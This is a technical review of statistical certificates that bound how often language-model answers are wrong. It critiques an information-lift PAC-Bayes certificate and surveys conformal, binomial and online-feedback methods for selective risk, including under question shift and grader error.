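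If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and λ is 0.5, the best skeleton gives one token 1/3 and the other 2/3. The first token then has a lift of 0.41 nats and the second has none. Swapping the two skeleton probabilities gives an equally good skeleton, so the objective doesn't determine which token gets the lift.

At an exact optimum, the objective also limits every token's lift to at most ln(1/(1 − λ)), which is 0.36 nats for λ = 0.3 and 1.20 nats for λ = 0.7 (own derivation). A fully optimised skeleton with λ in the recommended range therefore couldn't give "BRCA1" its lift of 2.3 nats. A lift that large would require, for example, an n-gram skeleton or an optimisation that stops early.

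### Access to token probabilities

The certificate needs the log-probability of each token, but not the model's internal weights. Akter and colleagues name GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and PaLM-2 among the commercial models that provide these log-probabilities, though access may be narrower in practice. leochlon's *hallbayes* repository now contains a successor to HallBayes called Berry, which also needs token log-probabilities. Berry supports OpenAI-compatible services and Google's Gemini, but not Anthropic's models, because Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores the setting that requests log-probabilities.

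Many services return probabilities for only the k most likely tokens at each position. The paper estimates the rest by assuming that probability falls as a power of a token's rank. It fits this curve to the visible probabilities, and if the fit is poor (R² of 0.8 or less), it spreads the missing probability evenly over the remaining vocabulary.

For a token outside the visible list, the method then adds ln(1 + M/s) to the clipped lift, where M is the total missing probability and s is the average probability of an unlisted token. M/s is therefore the number of unlisted tokens, so for a given k the addition depends only on the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 5, it is 10.8 nats (own arithmetic). One such token alone would push a summed budget past the threshold of 4.5, even though the model gave that token a low probability. In the paper's simulation on NQ-Open,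 a set of factual questions, limiting access to five tokens cut coverage from 82.1% to 67.3%, so the correction does not fully make up for the missing probabilities.

### Setting the threshold

The calibration algorithm takes n clipped lifts, one for each calibration example. It estimates the variance factor v and the scale c of the sub-gamma condition from them and sets

threshold = calibration mean − √(2v·ln(1/delta)/n) − c·ln(1/delta)/n.

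For GPT-4 on NQ-Open, the paper estimates v at 2.34 and c at 0.15. With n = 500 and delta at 5%, the threshold is 0.17 nats below the calibration mean (own arithmetic). A calibration mean of 4.67 would give the threshold of 4.5 in the BRCA1 example. The comparison makes sense only if each calibration example contributes a number on the same scale as the answer budget.

In a second description, also in the appendix, the developer inverts the PAC-Bayes bound to find the lowest threshold that keeps selective risk within r. The algorithm above also lists r as an input, but r doesn't appear in its formula, so it is unclear whether the bound controls the error rate at all.

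### What the paper claims

The central theorem is the sub-gamma PAC-Bayes bound with skeletons in place of candidate rules. With probability at least 1 − delta, the true mean lift, averaged over the posterior, is at most the calibration mean plus √(2vA) + cA, where A is again (KL + ln(1/delta))/n. For a single preset skeleton, the KL term disappears, and the margin becomes the one used in the threshold formula. The paper uses this theorem to derive its main guarantee, that the selective risk of the calibrated rule is at most r with probability at least 1 − delta.

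The paper also claims, as a theorem, that if the skeleton differs from an ideal one by at most η in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens), selective risk rises by at most a constant times η. The constant is inversely proportional to a lower limit on the skeletons' token probabilities, so the guarantee is weak for a skeleton that gives some tokens almost no probability. In the paper's stress tests, replacing the skeleton with a uniform random one raised risk by 10% to 15% and lowered coverage by 25% to 32%.

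The paper also claims that the system can certify an answer before it has processed every token. An ordinary 95% bound covers one check at a preset time, so checking it after every token would increase the chance that it fails at least once. An anytime-valid bound covers all the checks together. The proof uses a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/delta is at most delta.

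This requires a wider margin, in which ln(1/delta) becomes ln(1/delta) + ln(ln(e·t)) after t steps. With the NQ-Open values for v and c, the running mean has to exceed the threshold by 1.05 nats after 20 tokens and by 0.48 after 100 (own arithmetic). Akter and colleagues report that early stopping cut the tokens GPT-4 processed by 32% and latency from 1,200 to 820 milliseconds. The difference between the two averages matters here too, because the proof treats each step as an independent calibration draw, while the stopping rule treats it as a token in one answer.

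The last safeguard checks the sub-gamma assumption. The method fits a sub-gamma distribution to the calibration lifts and applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. About 85% of dataset-model combinations passed. If the p-value is below 0.05, the method multiplies v and c by 1 + (0.05 − p)/0.05, a factor between 1 and 2, and recalculates the threshold. Akter and colleagues say that this keeps the guarantee valid and typically reduces coverage by 2 to 4 percentage points. However, for LLaMA-2 on NQ-Open they report using a factor of 1.6, although their formula gives 1.18 for the p-value of 0.041.

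### The authors' stated limits

Akter and colleagues stress that the certificate is meant to control how often answers are wrong, not how much harm the wrong ones do. In one of their examples, a dangerous answer recommends 20 mg of warfarin a day, while they give the standard dose as 2 to 10 mg. Under a 2% target, that answer counts as one error, the same as a wrong publication date. If the system returned 1,000 answers and 20 were wrong, it would meet the target even if all 20 recommended dangerous doses.

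The researchers report that the method blocked 96% of critical errors on a set of 100 biomedical examples chosen for confident and harmful errors. They call this an empirical result, not a safety guarantee, because the theory doesn't link harm to low lift. For high-stakes uses, they recommend a separate detector for harmful answers.

The paper also acknowledges that performance depends on the quality of the skeleton. A biased skeleton could make the system abstain more often on some topics or for some groups of people. Training a model on human preferences makes certification harder, according to the paper, because it concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer outputs. An attacker could also write false answers designed to have high lift. To counter this, the paper suggests using several skeletons or training them against such attacks.

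## Does the information-lift theorem limit the error rate?

The central theorem that Akter and colleagues state for the information-lift certificate bounds the average lift, which is not an error rate. Whether any answer is right or wrong plays no part in the inequality. (All recalculated figures and invented examples below are own arithmetic.)

### What the calibration algorithm leaves out

A developer who wants an error rate of 0.1% gets the same threshold as one who would accept 30%, because the threshold formula doesn't contain the target risk r. For GPT-4 on NQ-Open, both thresholds are the mean lift minus 0.17 nats. If the lifts are roughly normal with a variance of 2.34, the system then answers about 54% of questions, however accurate the model is. More data doesn't help, because it only shrinks the margin and moves the threshold closer to the mean lift.

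The algorithm also uses no grades. Suppose it sets a threshold at which 2% of the returned answers are wrong. If every grade were swapped, so that right answers became wrong and wrong answers became right, the lifts and the threshold would stay the same, but selective risk would be 98%. For any threshold chosen without grades, selective risk is at least 50% in one of these two cases, unless the system answers nothing. No such method can guarantee a 2% target without an assumption about how lift relates to correctness.

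The paper's other recipe, inverting the bound, can't work either, because the bound doesn't include selective risk. The developer would also need to know how lift relates to errors, for example that at most 2% of answers with a lift above 4.5 are wrong. Neither the theorem nor its sub-gamma assumption provides this information, and a developer who already had it could set the threshold without the theorem.

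### A population where only wrong answers pass

If the model gives a false answer a probability of 0.9 and the skeleton gives it 0.001, the lift is ln 900, or 6.8 nats, well above the threshold of 4.5 in the BRCA1 example.

A whole population of questions can behave this way. Each answer in the table is a single token, so the budget is the same whether it is a sum or a mean.

| Answers | Share of questions | Model probability | Skeleton probability | Lift |
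|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| Wrong | 30% | 0.90 | 0.001 | 6.8 |

The mean lift is 2.8. With 500 independent calibration examples and valid values of v and c, the algorithm sets the threshold at about 2.5. The system then answers 30% of the questions and gets all of them wrong. Without abstention, its error rate would be 30%. The theorem still holds, because the calibration mean is a good estimate of the true mean lift.

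The example is extreme, but it needs no attacker, only a model that is sometimes confidently wrong in words that the skeleton finds unlikely.

A low skeleton probability would raise a claim's lift, but the paper uses it to explain why dangerous claims have low lift. Its example, the false claim that cimetidine is a standard treatment for lung cancer, had a budget of 2.1. The claim belongs to a set of harmful errors limited to answers to which the model gave a probability above 0.7. If that probability applies to the whole answer and the budget is a sum, the skeleton must have given the claim a probability of at least 8.6%, which is high for a complete sentence.

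The paper's financial example has the same problem. GPT-4 wrongly answered that a company may disclose confidential information to a favoured analyst who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. The budget was 1.8, which the paper attributes to the skeleton giving the claim a very low probability. The method may well have blocked 96% of the harmful biomedical errors, as reported, but low skeleton probabilities can't be the reason. The skeleton may instead have given the false claims nearly as high a probability as the model did.

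When the skeleton is made by smoothing the model's own probabilities, lift depends only on those probabilities, so a true answer and a false one with the same probabilities have the same lift.

### Heavy tails and clipped lifts

Clipping keeps every lift between 0 and 12, so standard inequalities for variables with a known range apply, although the paper justifies its sub-gamma analysis by arguing that lifts have heavy tails that ordinary bounds can't handle. The table gives the margin on the mean lift for n = 500 and delta = 5%.

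| Bound | Information used | Margin in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Range of 12 | 0.66 |
| Bernstein, sample variance | Range and a sample variance of 2.34 | 0.39 |
| Bernstein, known variance | Range and a true variance of 2.34 | 0.19 |
| The paper's sub-gamma bound | Fitted v = 2.34 and c = 0.15 | 0.17 |

The second row uses Maurer and Pontil's 2009 version, which replaces the unknown variance with the sample variance. The third row is itself a sub-gamma bound, with c equal to a third of the range, or 4. The paper's margin is slightly smaller because its fitted c is only 0.15. With that value, the upper tail is close to a normal distribution's, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that lifts have heavy tails.

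Akter and colleagues report Hill indices between 1.5 and 2.3 as evidence of heavy tails. A Hill index estimates how fast a power-law tail falls. With an index of 1.5, for example, the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x^1.5. If the indices described the true tail, the paper's sub-gamma assumption would be false, because no power-law tail satisfies it. For an index of 2 or below, the variance is infinite, so even the variance factor v in that assumption can't exist.

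The estimates can't describe the true tail of a clipped lift, because a clipped lift never exceeds 12. Even unclipped lifts can't exceed ln(10⁸), or about 18.4, if every skeleton probability is at least 10⁻⁸, as in the paper's skeleton optimisation. The estimates may describe how the lifts fall off over part of their range, but this doesn't make Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality invalid.

The first version of the paper, which Akter and colleagues posted on 16 September 2025, includes a simulation in which lifts follow a Pareto distribution, the standard example of a power law. It reports that intervals from a Bernstein bound contained the true mean far less than 95% of the time, while intervals from the sub-gamma bound met the 95% target. The theorem doesn't apply to a power law, so this result can't confirm the theorem, even if a wider interval contains the mean more often. The text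 still contains a "TODO" to generate the figure.

Both versions report a similar failure of Bernstein's inequality on clipped lifts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. For independent lifts between 0 and 12, with the correct variance, a 95% Bernstein bound can't fail more than 5% of the time. If the reported bound failed more often than that, the likely causes are an underestimated variance, a wrong range or dependence between the lifts.

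### What a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can show

The paper checks the sub-gamma assumption with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. With 500 lifts, the usual test at the 5% level rejects a distribution fixed in advance if its cumulative curve differs from the observed one by more than about 0.061 at any point.

A much smaller difference than that can still matter a great deal if it is in the tail. Suppose lifts match the fitted distribution, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 2.34, except that 2% of them move to the upper limit of 12. The cumulative curves differ by at most 0.02, so the test will usually pass. But the variance is now about 3.5, and v can never be smaller than the variance, so the fitted value of 2.34 is invalid.

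The test also passes too easily because the developer fits the distribution to the same lifts used in the test. The fitted curve is closer to the data than a curve chosen in advance would be, and the standard p-value doesn't account for this. Even with a corrected p-value, a result above 0.05 would mean only that the test found no strong evidence of a poor fit.

A failed test doesn't show that the assumption is false either. Any variable between 0 and 12 satisfies the sub-gamma condition for suitable v and c, whatever its distribution. Clipping sets every negative lift to 0, which doesn't violate the condition but should often make token-level lifts fail the test. If a share p of the lifts is 0, any continuous curve must differ from the observed one by at least p/2 somewhere. With 500 lifts, the test therefore fails if more than about 12% of them are 0.

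Some of the reported results are hard to explain. On NQ-Open, the fit failed with 10 and 25 calibration examples but passed with 100 and 500. A poor fit is usually harder to detect in a small sample, so one would expect the reverse. With 10 examples, the paper reports an inflation factor of 2.0, which its formula gives only when the p-value is close to zero.

Akter and colleagues also report that LLaMA-2 on NQ-Open failed with a p-value of 0.041 after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. At the 0.05 level, the correction can reject a p-value of 0.041 only if it rejects at least 82% of the tests, but they report that about 15% of the combinations failed.

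### A fallback that lowers the threshold

When the test fails, the method multiplies v and c by a factor of up to 2. The algorithm subtracts the margin from the mean lift, so larger values of v and c lower the threshold. The first version of the paper says instead that the threshold must rise, which would make the system abstain more often.

The appendix of the revised paper gives a separate formula for the adjusted threshold. When both parameters grow by a factor a, it becomes

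new threshold = old threshold × (1 − √a)/a.

The table starts from a threshold of 4.5 and compares both rules with the coverage losses in the paper.

| Factor | Threshold from the algorithm | Threshold from the appendix formula | Reported loss of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 4.46 | −0.67 | 4.2% |
| 2.0 | 4.43 | −0.93 | 8.5% |

Clipped lifts are never negative, so a threshold of zero or below makes the system answer every question. Under the appendix formula, the system answers every question even with a factor of 1, which is supposed to leave the threshold unchanged. The appendix's formula for the change in coverage is also wrong, because it gives a 50% change when the threshold doesn't move. The reported losses must come from some other rule.

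Reversing the sign would give the behaviour the authors intended but still wouldn't limit the error rate. In the invented population above, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 5 changes nothing, because the system still returns only the wrong answers.

### Other gaps in the proof

The theorem needs some repairs even as a statement about mean lift. Its sub-gamma assumption limits how often lifts fall far above their mean. The upper bound on the true mean instead requires a limit on how often they fall far below it, because the bound can fail when the calibration sample has unusually low lifts. The proof wrongly applies the upper-tail limit to the lower tail. This is easy to fix because clipped lifts can't go below zero, which keeps their lower tail well controlled.

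At one point, the proof also drops the KL term, which is the PAC-Bayes bound's penalty for learning a skeleton. It puts all the posterior's weight on one skeleton, and the result is then claimed to hold for all skeletons at once. Dropping the term is valid only for a skeleton chosen without the calibration data.

An optimised skeleton doesn't incur this penalty if fixed settings determine it from the prompt and the model's probabilities, because it is then part of the score. But Akter and colleagues say they tuned the clipping limit, the weight λ in the skeleton objective and the weight of the prior by cross-validation on the calibration set. The published grid has three clipping limits and four values of λ, so choosing among the 12 combinations adds a penalty of ln 12, or 2.5 nats. That raises the margin on the mean lift from 0.17 to 0.23, without counting the tuning of the prior's weight.

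The first version of the paper added the KL term to v. The revised version adds it to ln(1/delta), which is the standard form, and describes the old form as looser. However, the old form gives a slightly smaller margin than the new one when KL = 5 nats, delta = 5% and the parameters are the inflated ones for LLaMA-2 on NQ-Open.

Dependence between tokens could be a bigger problem. The proof requires n independent lifts, but each token in an answer depends on the ones before it. If a developer pooled the tokens from 500 answers of 15 tokens each and treated all 7,500 as independent, the margin would be 0.04 nats. If the lifts within each answer were perfectly correlated, the developer would have only 500 independent observations, and the margin should be 0.17 nats. Averaging the lifts within each answer and counting each average as one observation avoids this problem if the questions are independent.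 Martingale methods can handle dependent tokens, but without further assumptions they bound an average of each token's expected lift given the preceding text. This average can differ between answers and from the population mean.

### From skeleton distance to risk

There are several gaps in the paper's proof that selective risk rises by at most a constant times η, the skeleton's distance from an ideal one. The proof first bounds the change in average lift by 2η divided by the smallest skeleton probability. If η is 1% and the smallest probability is 10⁻⁸, the bound is two million nats. Clipping reduces the bound to 12 nats, which is the lift's entire range.

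The next step infers a change in risk from a change in average lift, but the average can change little while the lift of particular answers changes a lot. Suppose the ideal skeleton gives a false answer a probability of 0.02 and the replacement gives it 0.001. The two skeletons can differ by as little as 0.019 in total variation distance. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9, its lift rises from 3.8 to 6.8, enough to cross a threshold of 4.5.

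The proof also assumes that not too many budgets lie near the threshold, so that a small shift affects few answers. The peak density of an average of n lifts usually grows in proportion to √n, because averages become more concentrated as n increases, but the proof treats it as shrinking in proportion to 1/√n.

Selective risk also depends on coverage, which the theorem's constant does not include. If a system answers 5% of questions, all correctly, and a small shift adds wrong answers to another 2%, selective risk rises from 0% to 29%. At 80% coverage, the same shift would raise it to 2.4%.

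Even a correct version of this theorem would only compare two skeletons. It could show that the risk is close to the ideal skeleton's, but to limit the error rate, the paper would still have to bound the ideal skeleton's risk.

The stress tests suggest the same gap. Akter and colleagues report that corrupting the skeleton at 50% strength raised risk by 7.8% and cut coverage by 17.5%. If the first figure is in percentage points, risk rose from near 2% to near 10%. They describe this as graceful degradation that matches the theory, but they also say the guarantee holds for any skeleton. If it does, recalibrating with a corrupted skeleton should keep selective risk within 2% and reduce only coverage. If they kept the old threshold instead, the test measures the effect of changing the score after calibration, which the original certificate doesn't cover.

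### What a probability ratio can guarantee

A ratio between two models' probabilities can support a rigorous bound when the bound is on how likely an output is, rather than on whether it is true. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses such a ratio to keep a chatbot on topic, even when a user writes prompts designed to make it stray.

Their method, VALID, pairs a general language model with a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. For a medical chatbot, they use Llama-3-8B with a guide trained on medical questions and answers. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so the prompt can't manipulate it. The general model proposes an answer y of N tokens, and the system returns it if

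log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ k × N,

where x is the prompt, L(y|x) is the general model's probability for the answer, G(y) is the guide's and k is a preset limit. Otherwise, the system tries again, up to T times, and then abstains.

The guarantee follows almost directly from this rule. The system can return y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so each attempt returns y with at most that probability. Over T attempts, the probability is at most

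T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

This holds for every prompt, because x doesn't appear in the bound. The proof needs no calibration data and no assumption about tails.

The paper illustrates the ratio with a model that gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in an on-topic text and 0.01 in an off-topic one. With k = 2, the system returns the on-topic text, whose log ratio per token is 1, and rejects the off-topic one, whose log ratio per token is 3.3. For an off-topic text of ten tokens and a single attempt, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁴. A different prompt might lower the model's probability of writing that text enough for it to pass, but the probability of returning it would still be within the bound.

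The bound applies to each possible output separately. Emde and colleagues note that summing it over every off-topic text is intractable, so they look at the worst case in a finite collection of such texts. They suggest that a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one response from this collection per year should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹.

VALID rejects an answer when the ratio of the general model's probability to the guide's is high, whereas the lift certificate treats a high value of its own ratio as a reason to answer. Neither ratio measures truth, because a false statement about warfarin can be on topic, and a guide trained on medical text may assign its wording a high probability.

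The lift rule does support a similar bound (own derivation). Suppose the system answers only if the total unclipped lift is at least 4.5. Every answer that passes is then at least e^4.5, or about 90, times as likely under the model as under the skeleton. The model's probabilities for these answers add up to at most 1, so the skeleton's add up to at most about 1/90. The skeleton would therefore produce a passing answer at most about 1.1% of the time, whether or not such answers are true.

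### Lift as an ordinary score

To limit the error rate, a developer can treat lift like any other confidence score. The developer first fixes the skeleton, the clipping limit and the way of combining token lifts, using separate data for any tuning. People or a reliable grader then label the calibration answers as right or wrong, and the developer tests preset thresholds with exact binomial bounds. This procedure bounds an error count directly, so it needs no sub-gamma condition, and no KL term unless the developer learns the score from the same labels.

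In the invented population, every answer above the original threshold is wrong. The developer would see this from the labels and would almost certainly get no certificate for that threshold. If separate development data had shown the pattern, the developer could reverse the score and answer only when lift is low. If all 350 calibration answers selected this way were right, the exact bound on selective risk would be 0.85%.

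The 2025 experiments may already have relied on labels in this way. Akter and colleagues say they chose each method's threshold to give a risk of about 2% on validation data, and they advise checking the threshold on held-out data. This tuning could explain error rates near the target, even though the theorem doesn't. But a 2% rate measured on the data used to choose the threshold includes no finite-sample margin and no correction for the thresholds tried.

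The same researchers have since adopted the repair in *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026). They write that a large lift shows that evidence influenced the output, "not that the output is correct", and that the 2025 certificate does not certify factual correctness. They describe lift as a ranking score that needs statistical calibration to produce a guarantee. In November 2025, the dblp computer science bibliography listed their earlier paper only as a preprint.

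In the 2026 method, the skeleton is the same model with the retrieved documents removed from its prompt. The system averages the clipped lifts over an answer and divides by the clipping limit, giving a score between 0 and 1. Several organisations that can't share their data each report how many answers fall in each score range and how many of those are wrong. They can add random noise to protect privacy. The method computes bounds from these counts to certify that selective risk is at most r. It also requires coverage of at least 5%, so a system that never answers can't be certified. The bounds cover all preset thresholds and all rounds of data collection together, so the operator can check the results repeatedly and stop at any time.

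The experiments use two collections of labelled answers. In RAGTruth, people marked the claims that the retrieved documents didn't support. In HaluEval's question-answering set, half the answers are hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote. The table shows the results for information lift without privacy noise.

| Dataset | Target risk | Trials with a certificate | Coverage when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
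| HaluEval question answering | 10% | None | None |
| HaluEval question answering | 20% | 200 of 200 | 14.0% |
| RAGTruth question answering | 10% or 20% | None | None |
| RAGTruth question answering | 30% | 200 of 200 | 26.6% |

Akter and colleagues added the 30% target after registering the other two, and call that analysis exploratory. Even the successful trials don't establish a guarantee for new questions. On HaluEval, each trial drew an average of about 19,000 examples, with repetition, from only 480 answers, so the certificate applies only to those 480. Of 320 separate answers, the system accepted about 45 per trial, and about five of those were wrong. The 95% interval for the error rate is 3.7% to 24.1%, which extends past the 20% target.

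An exact binomial bound can use the 480 answers without resampling them. At 14% coverage, the system accepts about 67 answers and makes about five errors, which gives a 95% upper bound of 15% on the error rate. If the developer had fixed that threshold in advance and the 480 answers were independent draws from the intended population, this bound would have certified the 20% target for new questions.

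The researchers also compared lift with an adaptation of ReDeEP, a hallucination detector that uses signals from inside the model. On the same RAGTruth answers, lift produced no certificates, while the ReDeEP-style score produced one in every question-answering trial. On HaluEval question answering, the order reversed. Each score certified exactly one of the six combinations of dataset and task, and the two combinations were different. Akter and colleagues therefore do not claim that lift is the better score, and they designed the certificate to work with any bounded score.

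## What breaks a valid guarantee once the system is in use?

An exact binomial certificate has no tail assumption that could fail, but it covers only one system, one population of questions and one grader, all as they were at calibration. Any of them can change later without a visible sign. (Invented examples and recalculated figures below are own arithmetic.)

### When the questions change

Suppose a system answers easy questions with an error rate of 1% and hard ones with an error rate of 8%. If hard questions make up 10% of its answers, selective risk is 1.7%, and a large calibration set could certify a 2% target. If their share rises to 40%, selective risk is 3.8%, even though the model, the score and the threshold haven't changed. The system misses the target whenever more than one in seven of its answers are to hard questions.

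To notice a rise in the error rate, the developer has to keep grading a random sample of the returned answers. Suppose the developer grades 400 answers a month and treats 14 or more errors as an alarm. At a true error rate of 2%, there is a 3.3% chance of a false alarm each month. If the rate rises to 3.8%, the chance of an alarm is about 66% each month, so the rise could go unnoticed for a month or two. If the system can recognise hard questions, it can bring the error rate back to 2% by declining three quarters of them, but it then gives up 30 of every 100 answers.

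*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, which proposes the HG-CRC method, measured this kind of failure on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. The target error rate was 10% and delta was 5%. The calibration questions were split evenly among easy, medium and hard, while half of the test questions were hard. The table gives the share of 500 random splits in which the test error rate exceeded 10%.

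| Model | Same mix of questions | More hard questions | More hard questions, one threshold per difficulty level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

The first column is already above 5%. The paper attributes this to the small calibration set, but a Clopper-Pearson bound allows for a small sample. More likely causes are noise in the test halves and the selection rule, which has the same flaw as CIC's because it tries 100 thresholds without a correction or a stopping rule. The increase from the first column to the second is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

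The experiment also defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score, which might have exaggerated the effect. When a different model's score defined difficulty, the shares in the second column became 31%, 36% and 39%, so the failure doesn't depend on using the model's own score.

Larger shifts do more damage to the guarantee. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, such as from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. With a 10% target, the error rate among returned answers exceeded 10% in 14 of 16 transfers. Without a shift, only 1 of 261 certified thresholds exceeded its target on test data. This comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the shift, because some of the 16 thresholds may never have had a valid certificate. Kotte also found that almost nothing in these kinds of task could be certified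 at 10% even without a shift.

A shift towards easier questions reduces coverage instead. In the HG-CRC experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 28.8% of ARC-Challenge questions when it used a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark. New ARC labels helped only when there were enough of them. With 25, no threshold passed, because a 10% error target requires at least 29 accepted answers with no errors. Coverage was 27.7% with 50 labels, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500. Adding the old MMLU-Pro labels to the 500 new ones reduced coverage to 41.7%, so a developer with enough new labels may do better discarding the old ones.

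A better score can also help when the inputs change. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2026) derives scores from likelihood ratios and reports that they outperform existing scores under such shifts on image and language tasks. But a score that ranks answers well on new questions still needs a threshold calibrated on those questions before it can provide a guarantee.

### Screening out unfamiliar questions

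A system can also decline questions that look unlike its calibration data. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, ACL 2025) does this for conformal prediction sets. It computes a p-value for each new question as in conformal alignment, but counts the calibration questions on which the model was at least as uncertain as on the new one. If there are three such questions out of 99, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04, and a system testing at the 5% level declines to answer. A stricter version counts such a question only if the method's own prediction set for it contains the right answer.

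The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro. When the prediction sets were calibrated on psychology questions with a miss-rate limit of 28%, they missed the right answer to mathematics questions 83% of the time. After screening, the miss rate was 15%. Both figures are miss rates of sets, not selective risk, and the second covers only the mathematics questions that passed the screen. If most of them failed it, the system achieves the lower rate mainly by declining mathematics questions. Even when nothing has changed, a screening test at the 5% level can decline up to 5% of ordinary questions.

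Passing the screen doesn't prove that a question belongs to the calibration population. The screen measures only uncertainty, so a question passes if the model is confident, even when its answer is wrong. If 2% of the model's confident answers were wrong in psychology and 30% were wrong in mathematics, the screen wouldn't detect the difference. The screen helps filter out visibly strange inputs, but the developer still needs labels from a new subject to certify anything about that subject.

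Wang and colleagues also report small overshoots within a single subject, and blame outliers that violate exchangeability. On health questions with a 10% limit, for example, one model's miss rate averaged 10.2%. But they split each subject's questions at random, which makes the calibration and test questions exchangeable by construction. The standard deviation across the 100 splits was 2.9 points, so an overshoot of 0.2 points is within sampling noise.

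### Learning the threshold from user feedback

If the questions keep changing, the system could keep adjusting its threshold. But users can rate only the answers they see, so when the system abstains, nobody finds out whether the withheld answer was right.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) proposes ExAUL, a method for this setting that learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. It makes no assumption about where the questions come from, so an adversary may choose each one after watching the system's earlier behaviour.

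ExAUL keeps a weight for each of, say, 1,000 thresholds. For each question, it draws a threshold at random in proportion to the weights, answers or abstains, and records a loss. Thresholds lose weight as they accumulate losses. The loss is 0 for a right answer, λ/(1 + λ) for a wrong one and (1 + λr)/(1 + λ) for an abstention, where r is the target risk and the paper sets λ to the square root of the number of questions, T. With T = 30,000 and r = 10%, the loss is 0.994 for a wrong answer and 0.105 for an abstention, which is almost Chow's rule with an abstention penalty equal to the target risk.

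One rating gives information about many thresholds. If an answer has a score of 0.7, the system would have returned it at any threshold up to 0.7, so a thumbs down counts against all of those thresholds. If the system abstains, it would also have abstained at every threshold above the score, and ExAUL assigns them all the same loss. It gets no information about the thresholds at which the system would have answered.

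The theory bounds the regret, which is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. To turn this into a statement about errors, Lee and colleagues define V as the number of wrong answers minus r times the number of answers. The system meets its target when V is zero or less. One of the available thresholds never answers, and its total loss is simply T abstentions. The best threshold is at least as good as that one, so the system's total loss can exceed the cost of T abstentions by at most the regret. Writing out both totals and rearranging gives

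V ≤ (number of answers + (1 + λ) × regret)/λ.

The regret grows roughly as √T. With λ = √T, so does V, and the excess per question therefore shrinks as 1/√T.

The constants are large, however. With 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions, delta at 5% and 70% coverage, the theorem guarantees only that selective risk will be at most 10.5 percentage points above the target, so a developer who sets a 10% target gets a guarantee of 20.5%. Reducing the excess to one percentage point would take about 3.3 million questions.

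The guarantee also applies only to the run as a whole. At 70% coverage, those 30,000 questions produce 21,000 answers, and the theorem allows about 4,300 of them to be wrong. All 4,300 could come at the start, or in a row after the questions change. A fixed threshold with a PAC-style certificate has a selective risk of at most r from the first answer onwards, as long as nothing changes and the calibration set is not one of those for which the certificate fails. With online learning, early users get the extra errors made while the algorithm is still finding the threshold.

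The experiments show the same limits on a smaller scale. The researchers ran ExAUL with GPT-5.4 on streams of 60,000 questions drawn at random from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, with a selective risk target of 10%. Selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four fifths did. The higher figure is above the target but within what the theorem allows. Across these mixed streams, the error rate was about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. In simulated conversations about short passages, selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% for a system that never abstained.

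Kotte tested an older method, adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold a small step after each outcome. When the data drifted gradually over time, it reduced the share of configurations that missed their target from 60% to 4%. On the 16 transfers between datasets it did no better than a fixed threshold, missing the 10% target in 14. (The published formula lowers the threshold after an error, which would let more answers through. This is probably a slip in the sign, since the method could hardly have helped with gradual drift otherwise.)

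Kotte also proves that feedback on answered questions alone can't guarantee selective risk at every moment if the questions may change arbitrarily. For example, the system has no labels when it gives its first answer, and if that answer is wrong, the error rate so far is 100%. A monitor that also received labels for the withheld answers stayed within the target on all 16 transfers, because it abstained whenever it couldn't certify the risk. On other streams, where the target was feasible, it answered 65% to 97% of the inputs. But a person or an automatic checker has to grade every answer, including the withheld ones, which few services could sustain for long.

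### When the grader is wrong

If the grader misses one error in five, a system certified at a 2% error rate may have a true error rate of 2.5%.

The developer can estimate the grader's miss rate by having experts regrade a sample, and can lower the certified limit to compensate. To guarantee a true rate of 2% with this grader, the developer has to certify a measured rate of 1.6%. Among 400 accepted answers, that allows two reported errors instead of three. The miss rate is also uncertain, though. If experts find that the grader missed 10 of 50 wrong answers, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 32%, and the true rate behind a certified 2% could be as high as 2.9%. This figure requires both the certified limit and the bound on the miss rate to hold, so its failure probability may be up to 10%.

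Graders also mark some right answers wrong. If the true error rate is 2% and a grader misses a fifth of the errors but fails 0.4% of the right answers, the measured error rate is still almost exactly 2%. Because right answers are so much more common, even a small tendency to reject them can outweigh a large tendency to miss errors.

This explains the results when the HG-CRC paper flipped a random share of the calibration labels for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, again with a 10% target. The table gives averages over 500 splits.

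| Labels flipped | Coverage | True selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% |

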